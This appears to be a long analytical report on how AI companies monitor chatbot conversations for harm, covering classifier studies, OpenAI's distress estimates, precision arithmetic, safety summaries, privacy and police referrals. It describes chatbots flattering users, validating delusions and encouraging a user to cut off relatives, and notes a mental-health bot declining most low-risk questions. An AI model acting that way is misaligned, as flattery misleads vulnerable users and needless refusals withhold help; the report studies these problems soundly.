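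OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried a different kind of aggregate monitoring in a March 2025 project. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations to look for "affective cues", or signs of emotional involvement, mainly among people who used ChatGPT's voice mode. Adler later ran the classifiers this project produced on Allan Brooks's transcript.

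The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each a short set of instructions to a language model. Five asked broad questions about a whole conversation, such as whether the user seemed lonely or dependent on the chatbot. The other 20 looked for particular behaviour, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name, and ran only if the answer to a related broad question was yes.

The software kept only the labels, but it attached them to internal user identifiers. This let OpenAI follow the same person across conversations, which Sharma and colleagues couldn't do. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most triggered a typical classifier in less than 1% of their conversations. The most affected tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most users' rates stayed level or fell, but a small group's rose.

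A random sample of conversations doesn't show whether the same people keep having harmful ones. If 76 conversations in 100,000 have severe distortion potential, they could belong to 76 people who each had one bad conversation, or to three people who had one every day. Those three people would be in far more danger, and a company would need a different remedy for them. Phang and colleagues warn that effects on such a small group may not show up when researchers average or sample across all users.

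The researchers also compared the classifiers' labels with survey answers from around 400 users who spoke mostly English, the only language the study covered. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with affective cues, which suggests that the classifiers measured something real. But the survey appeared as a pop-up that people could ignore, so those who answered may not have been typical.

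In a 28-day trial, 981 people filled in questionnaires about loneliness, social contact and dependence. Those who used ChatGPT the most ended up lonelier and saw less of other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the kind of topic, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot. People who socialised less at the start also tended to use it more, so the study can't show whether heavy use caused the isolation.

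Participants in the trial agreed to let researchers study their chats and also reported on their lives outside them, so the researchers could compare the two, which monitoring alone does not allow. Neither part of the study measured whether validation was warranted. A chatbot that calmly assured a user that her sister was in the wrong, without using pet names or declaring affection, might trigger few of the classifiers.

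### What a developer can do with the results

Aggregate results can help a developer find problems to fix. For example, the finding that Claude most often misled people about what others think or feel suggests training it to admit that it can't know. The developer could then repeat the measurement to see whether the rate had fallen, which counts of complaints and lawsuits can't show.

The person in the conversation gets nothing from aggregate analysis. Sharma and colleagues published their results in January 2026, several weeks after the conversations took place, and by then a user who was about to cut contact with her sister would probably have done so. The researchers saw a description of her cluster and could not have known who she was. A company can act on what it learns from clusters when dealing with abuse, as Anthropic did when it banned the spam accounts. Doing the same for people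 in family quarrels would mean flagging individuals, and the company would have to be right about each of them.

Errors that would be unacceptable when judging a single conversation can be acceptable when estimating an aggregate rate. If a grader wrongly flags ten conversations and misses ten others, the total is still correct, even though the grader misjudged 20 conversations.

### Who can check the developer's figures

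Every rate in this section comes from a study that the developer's own staff worked on, using data that outsiders can't obtain. In Situational Intelligence's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (2026), researchers complain that AI companies release only the data they want people to see. One of the researchers, Anka Reuel, said that "there is no independent source to corroborate it".

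This doesn't prove that the figures are wrong. Sharma and colleagues reported several results that reflect badly on Anthropic, including the rise during 2025 and users' approval of risky conversations. They also published their grading instructions, so another company could apply them to its own chatbot. But nobody outside Anthropic can draw the same sample, choose a different week or read a conversation to check its grade. Outsiders also can't know about studies a company decided not to publish.

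In 2026, Anthropic partly answered this objection by letting three outside institutions design their own studies and run them through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, and by releasing the aggregate data. It believes this was the first time outside researchers had publicly run independent studies on an AI company's usage data. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude conversations, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received results from about 250,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding tool. The conversations and sessions all dated from April and May 2026.

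According to Webull, an investment platform, one of the studies found that patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment in Claude conversations were similar to those in everyday internet browsing. This finding describes the experience of using the chatbot and doesn't show whether its advice was sound.

The outside researchers chose the questions but never saw the conversations. Anthropic drew the samples, paid for the runs and reviewed every cluster by hand before passing it on. Such a review is reasonable because a cluster might identify someone, but the researchers had to trust the company about what the sample contained and whether the summaries were faithful to it. Sharma and colleagues noticed in their own work that cluster summaries didn't always match the underlying conversations. An outsider who receives only the summaries can't spot such mismatches.

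An independent auditor could check the software's grading without publishing any private text. Users could volunteer their conversations, as the participants in OpenAI's trial did, and the auditor could have people grade the same conversations as the company's software. This would show how often the software and a careful reader disagree. The auditor could also ask the volunteers what happened afterwards. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the results wouldn't give a reliable rate for everyone.

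## What automatic flags on individual users can and cannot detect

When a company flags individual users, errors don't cancel out as they can in an aggregate rate. Someone the software wrongly flags may get a warning or a visit from the police, and someone it misses gets no help.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of users who show signs of trouble in a given week. The third column of the table multiplies each share by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

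| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. In the suicide row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

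Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety team got the figures for psychosis and attachment by analysing a statistical sample of conversations after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Earlier that year, the company wasn't searching chats for signs of distress, so it has published no comparable figure for the spring, when GPT-4o was at its most flattering. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the rates have risen or fallen since.

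The figures describe the users' mental state, not what the chatbot did. Some of the 560,000 would have been psychotic or manic even if they had never used ChatGPT, and it may have answered many of them well. A user whom it had talked into a false belief, meanwhile, might write about that belief calmly and show no sign of illness. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because those most vulnerable to constant validation include people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population. Even 5% of 800 million users is 40 million people, though most of them may never come to harm.

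OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably. A simple formula shows why:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Recall is the share of true cases that the software flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unaffected users that it flags by mistake. OpenAI didn't publish either figure, so the ones here are invented. With 90% recall and no false positives, a measured rate of 0.07% would mean a true rate of 0.078%, or about 622,000 people. With the same recall and a false-positive rate of 5 in 10,000, the true rate would be only 0.022%, or about 178,000 people.

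It did publish that its clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. But they were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, so the figure doesn't measure how well the software identifies people who are ill. The figure does suggest that even professionals who can read an exchange often disagree about what a good reply would be.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate of how many users are affected. Its later figures mostly measure how its models behave in tests. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in about 99% of responses, up from 86% for an earlier model, according to an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report relayed by Digital Trends in *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

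Such test scores can't be used to work out how many people are affected. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable responses on a new mental health test rose from 27% to 93% after one update. But OpenAI built the test from cases its models were handling badly, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

### Why most flags can be wrong

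A company that wants to help particular users needs to know how many of its flags are correct. This share is called precision, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all users who are true cases:

precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With 800 million users, OpenAI's base rate of 0.07% and an assumed recall of 90%, the software would correctly flag 504,000 people and miss 56,000. The number it flags by mistake depends on the false-positive rate, which is also assumed here.

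| Assumed false-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 504,000 | About 8 million | 6% |
| 0.1% | 504,000 | About 800,000 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 504,000 | About 80,000 | 86% |

If software wrongly flagged only 1% of unaffected users, 94% of its flags would still be wrong, because unaffected users far outnumber affected ones. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one unaffected user in 1,600. OpenAI compares the problem in a footnote to testing for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of cases.

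The rates in the table apply to a user's whole week, but software that checks every message has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it will flag someone who sends 100 harmless messages is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

In practice, the software's mistakes wouldn't be independent. A crime novelist might trigger it every day, while someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets might never trigger it. A company could wait for several flags before acting, but it would then miss a person who mentions suicide only once.

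Precision is much higher where true cases are more common. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for suicide and self-harm in Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. A fast program flags any user message that might be relevant, so it has high recall but produces many false positives. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages to filter these out. If it confirms a risk of suicide, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

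The researchers had another language model judge 20,000 real conversations, four times each. Psychologists then read conversations that the judge had flagged but the detector had not. They found no suicidal user who had gone without crisis resources, but three mentions of self-harm without suicidal intent had received no crisis response. Those three made up 0.38% of the sessions the judge had flagged.

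Those percentages imply that the judge flagged about 790 sessions, or nearly 4% of the total. With a base rate of 4% and the same assumed error rates as in the first row of the table, precision would be 79% instead of 6%. The operator of a general chatbot could get part of this benefit by checking only conversations in which people seek support. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that almost half of the severely distressed adults who use generative AI turn to it for help with their mental health, so true cases should be far more common in these conversations than in requests for code.

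The result for Ash calls for some caution, partly because most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The psychologists read only conversations that the judge had flagged, so the miss rate excludes any danger that both programs missed. In half of the sample, the judge had to flag a conversation in at least three of its four runs before anyone read it. Stamatis and colleagues call their miss rate a lower bound. The miss rate also doesn't measure how many users saw the banner without needing it.

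Even so, software can often detect suicide risk. The remaining difficulty is what to do about the people it flags by mistake.

### What a company does with a flag

Whether a precision of 6% is good enough depends on the response. Acting on a flag does more good than harm, on average, if

precision × benefit to a true case > (1 − precision) × harm to a false one

At a precision of 6%, the benefit has to be about 16 times the harm. At 39%, it has to be about 1.6 times.

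A gentler response to a flag can easily meet the stricter requirement. If ChatGPT asks a user whether she is all right and she is merely tired, she loses a few seconds, but the same question might matter a great deal to someone in danger. Alerting relatives or the police in response to the same flags would cause about eight million needless alarms a week.

Having employees check the flags first would be expensive. At five minutes per flag, checking all 8.5 million would take about 708,000 hours a week, the work of about 17,700 full-time reviewers. A company with fewer reviewers has to raise the threshold for sending them a case, which lowers recall.

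OpenAI grades its measures against violence in roughly this way. It announced several more on 30 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs. It will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after this happens several times. The company also bans users who break its rules on violence, and it reports a small number to the police.

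Even mild responses have a downside if software triggers them too readily. Stamatis and colleagues asked several models 30 questions about suicide, without the two-stage detector. GPT-5 and its two successors always directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. A student writing an essay on suicide prevention would have learned much more from the general models, though Ash was also far less likely to answer most of the riskier questions.

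The same reasoning applies to relationship advice. A chatbot that asked every angry user to consider the other person's feelings would sometimes ask a woman to consider the feelings of a man who hits her. That would do more harm than wasting a few seconds of her time, because she might stop asking for help.

### Why flattery is harder to flag than a crisis

A message about a suicide plan is itself evidence of danger because it describes the harm, even though the user may be joking or writing fiction. A chatbot's flattery usually reads as kindness, and its wording doesn't show whether it will hurt or help the user.

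Suppose the user had brought up the quarrel with her sister in several chats over a month. In the first week, she writes that her sister forgot her birthday, and the chatbot replies that this must have hurt. In the second, she wonders whether the forgotten birthday is part of a pattern, and the chatbot lists the other slights she has mentioned. Two weeks later, she asks whether she has to keep seeing someone who treats her this way, and the chatbot tells her she is allowed to put herself first.

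A reviewer who saw any one of these replies would probably approve it. The harm builds across the replies, because each one treats the previous one as fact and the chatbot never asks what the sister would say. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) makes a similar point about violence, that a message can seem harmless until someone reads it as part of a longer pattern.

Nina Vasan, one of the psychiatrists who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the newer model couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. Personal chats may also begin as something else. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes what the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei calls "relational drift", in which people get used to a chatbot at work,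 for example, and gradually start to ask it for advice about their lives. Software that chose which chats to monitor from the first few messages would miss the ones that became personal later.

Software has trouble with subtle signs even when the danger is medical. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic, which used 300 role-plays about suicide designed by 50 clinicians. The six models tested generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. A separate test on eating disorders included users who presented their behaviour as discipline or fitness. Responding to users, which Mpathic tested, isn't quite the same as flagging them, but both require software to recognise trouble that the user describes as something good. A user who has cut off her sister may likewise describe it as setting a boundary.

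A program could detect some sequences by adding up small signs over many messages, such as how often the chatbot endorses the user's account of another person and how often it asks for that person's side. In Allan Brooks's case, even a crude count would have stood out. In the sisters' case, the same count would also flag users whose relatives really had mistreated them, since the chatbot would often agree with them too.

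Longer transcripts can't fully solve this problem, because the deciding facts may lie outside the chat. Imagine that 100 users send a chatbot exactly the same account of a sister and receive the same encouragement to cut contact. In 60 cases the account is fair, and in 40 the user has left out an apology or her own part in the quarrel. Software that reads only the text has to treat all 100 alike. If it flags nobody, it misses 40 harmful replies, and if it flags everybody, it is wrong about 60. When a share q of identical transcripts involve harm, the lowest possible error rate is

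min(q, 1 − q)

which is 40% here. A better model can't reduce it, since there is nothing further in the text to read.

Users don't all write the same thing, and their wording sometimes reveals more than they intend. Someone upset that her sister forgot a birthday might mention in passing that the sister has called six times this week. A chatbot can also ask questions before giving advice, which adds facts to the transcript. But the user chooses what to answer, and she may not know why her sister forgot.

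Fiction is similarly hard to classify. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, points out that any detection system has to set a threshold between role-play, fantasy and serious intent. If a novelist asks the chatbot to play a friend who always takes the heroine's side, the transcript would look much like that of a user who is asking for herself and has changed the names.

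Deserved praise can also look identical to flattery. A user might describe how she handled a difficult meeting, and the chatbot might reply that she was brave and fair. The reply is accurate if the meeting went as she described, but her colleagues may remember it differently, and the chat contains only her account. Software could more easily check praise for a business plan or poem that she pasted into the chat, because it could examine the work itself, although critics often disagree about the quality of a poem.

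One might expect flattery to be easier to flag because it is more common than psychosis, and a higher base rate improves precision. An example with invented numbers suggests otherwise. Suppose that in a given week 1% of users receive unwarranted validation of an important personal decision, about 14 times the rate OpenAI gave for psychosis or mania. Because the signs are so ambiguous, assume that the software detects 70% of these users and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

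precision = 0.70 × 0.01 / (0.70 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 6.6%

This is about as low as in the first calculation, but the software would now flag around 85 million people a week. Human labellers would lack the same facts, so the company would need to learn what had happened in the users' lives to find out the software's real error rates.

The company might do better to flag the chatbot's reply instead of the user. It can tell from the text whether a reply recommends a drastic step before asking for the other side, without knowing who was at fault. It could then have the model try again, and the user would get a question about her sister without anyone having decided that she was being unfair. Some harmful replies would still get through, since a chatbot can ask the question and then ignore the answer.

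### How OpenAI carries warnings from one chat to the next

OpenAI has started to deal with danger that becomes clear only across several conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. If a user talks on Monday about wanting to hurt somebody and asks an ordinary-looking question about a weapon on Thursday, ChatGPT can take Monday's note into account before it answers.

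The notes are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory. The company says it keeps them for a limited time, which it doesn't specify, and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health experts helped decide when the model should write a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. The table shows how much more often ChatGPT reportedly gave the intended safe response. The results for several conversations come from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time.

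| Type of danger | Within one long conversation | Across several conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, which makes the improvements hard to interpret. If 50% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, leaving a 70% failure rate, or from 60% to 90%, leaving a 10% failure rate.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note could affect several later answers. For example, ChatGPT might treat a user as suicidal after she had asked about a friend's suicidal thoughts. In OpenAI's tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes, so any such mistakes didn't noticeably worsen ordinary use.

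The safety notes cover only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may later try similar methods for biological and cyber risks, but it doesn't mention unwarranted validation. Under the current rules, ChatGPT could encourage a user to cut off her sister, then her best friend, and then leave her husband over several months without making a safety note.

A similar note for relationships would be technically simple. It might record that the user has now asked about ending three relationships and that ChatGPT has supported her each time. It is much less obvious how ChatGPT should use this in its next answer. The user may be withdrawing from everyone who cares about her, or she may be leaving a controlling religious group that all three people belong to. A note that recorded only the number of breaks might lead ChatGPT to ask more questions, but one that described her as isolating herself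 would repeat the mistake of judging people after hearing only one side.

OpenAI seems to be paying more attention to ordinary problems. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most tests of AI in mental health have concentrated on emergencies. It presents a test, developed with help from more than 80 licensed experts, that covers a wider range of conversations, including ones about difficult relationships. The test could help before release by showing whether a model tends to give balanced advice, but it can't identify which of the billion people using the model have received bad advice.

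### What privacy takes away

Software can't follow a sequence of chats without a record of it, and users have good reasons not to leave one. The user in the example may delete her chats about her sister because the two of them share a computer. A woman planning to leave a violent husband may delete hers because he checks her phone.

Deleting a chat affects later searches more than live flags, because software that reads each message as it arrives has already checked the chat. But if the company erases its copy too, nobody can review the conversation when a new kind of harm becomes known, or check whether a flag was right. Short retention periods have the same effect for every user, and they make slow harms especially hard to detect. If a company keeps chats for 30 days and a family rift develops over a year, the company will never have the first complaint and the final break on record at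 the same time.

The software can detect even less in a temporary chat, which leaves no history and doesn't draw on memory. A user who discussed her sister in ten temporary chats would look like ten people with a minor complaint. The memory profiles that Jain and colleagues tested increased sycophancy in several models, so temporary chats may make the chatbot less flattering even though they make any harm harder to detect.

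People can also use chatbots from several companies. Brooks developed his delusion with ChatGPT and gave it up with the help of Gemini, so neither OpenAI nor Google could have recognised the whole episode from its own data. Even a single company may fail to connect two accounts belonging to the same person. The Tumbler Ridge killer had a second ChatGPT account that OpenAI's system for detecting banned users missed. OpenAI found it only after her name became public, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy.

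Companies could share their flags, as banks do with suspected fraud. But a flag that someone may be delusional is far more sensitive than one about a stolen card, and a mistaken one would follow the user to every chatbot she tried.

Some assistants run entirely on the user's phone or laptop, and others could process messages on servers set up so that the company's staff can't read them. In either case, the company can't search the conversations or pass them to a reviewer. Detection would still be possible, because a classifier can run on the same device or protected server as the chatbot. The classifier could prompt a gentler answer or display a crisis line without alerting anyone else.

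Strong privacy therefore limits escalation more than detection. For flattery harm, this may be a smaller loss than it seems, since such uncertain flags could justify only the mild responses anyway. The company would have more trouble checking whether its classifier worked, and would have to rely on tests and on volunteers who share their chats.

### Whether a person should read flagged chats

A mild response can be inadequate when someone's life may be in danger. OpenAI uses classifiers and other software to look for signs of possible violence. Trained staff then assess what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or refer the case for deeper investigation. If the company finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies the police. Users can appeal against bans.

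OpenAI has treated suicide differently. In 2025 it said it wouldn't refer cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy, according to Osano's *Building the plane while flying it*. ChatGPT instead directed users to a crisis line, and OpenAI has since added alerts to parents and to contacts nominated by users.

The main argument for human review is that people understand context better than classifiers do. A reviewer can often recognise that a violent scene belongs to a film script and avoid banning the writer. If reviewers kept 90% of the correct flags from the first calculation and dismissed 99% of the false ones, precision would rise from 6% to 85%, although recall would fall from 90% to 81%. This calculation again uses invented figures and assumes that reviewers notice things the software missed, which is less likely when both have only one side of a family quarrel.

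The Tumbler Ridge case shows that people can read a user's messages carefully and still disagree about them. About a dozen OpenAI employees examined the future killer's messages in June 2025, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing The Wall Street Journal. Some saw a possible threat and wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the standard for calling the police. O'Leary writes that the company didn't report the account because it hadn't identified credible and imminent planning, but has since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account today. Sam Altman later apologised to the community.

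The company had serious reasons for caution. It told reporters that it tries to avoid over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The shooter's messages look more conclusive in hindsight than they would have at the time, among messages from all the other users who described violence that month and never hurt anyone.

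A mistaken report can also be hard to undo. CityNews quotes Leyton-Brown on automatic systems that reported parents for photographs of their children in the bath, and on innocent people who struggled to get their names off no-fly lists. He doesn't oppose monitoring in principle, but argues that society should help decide how it works rather than leave that to companies.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week. Bot Mutiny notes that the company gave no breakdown of them, so outsiders can't tell how many concerned real threats or what the police did. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on the subject in early 2027 and an update every six months. The public could judge the precision of the referrals only if the report included how many turned out to be unfounded, and judging recall would require finding dangerous users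 whom OpenAI never referred.

Perhaps the most serious objection to escalation is that it could silence the people it is meant to help. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that its staff might pass threats to the police, many users were furious, Al-Sibai reported in Futurism. Anger online doesn't prove that people changed what they told the chatbot, and there seems to be no good measurement of how many did. The possible effect on detection is easy to calculate:

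effective recall = recall × (1 − share of true cases who stop confiding)

A flag that detects 90% of people in danger would detect only 60% if a third of them stopped mentioning the danger to the chatbot. Those who stopped would also lose whatever help the chatbot had been giving them, including its advice to call a crisis line.

The case of Sophie Rottenberg supports arguments both for and against alerts. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the 29-year-old told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, but not her therapist, parents or best friend. An alert might have reached someone who could have helped her before she died. But she may have confided in ChatGPT because it couldn't tell anyone, in which case she wouldn't have told a chatbot known to send alerts either. Her family can't know which is true, and the answer may differ for other people in her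 position.

Liability may make companies reluctant to look closely at users' conversations. In a Korean law column, *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, 정 (2026) argues that a company that actively searches for dangerous conversations may bear a heavier responsibility than one that never looked. Under Korean law, it could face a negligence claim if it stayed silent and a privacy claim if it reported the user. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, which now include one by the government of British Columbia, the courts will have to judge whether OpenAI's own threshold for reporting met its legal duty of care. 정 recommends settling in advance who decides and on what criteria, and keeping a tamper-proof record of the reasons.

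Such a record would be useful in a case about a threatened shooting, where a court can compare the decision with what happened. But if a chatbot has told a user that she is right about her sister, the only reason the reviewer could record for contacting anyone would be a guess about the sister, who isn't in the conversation.
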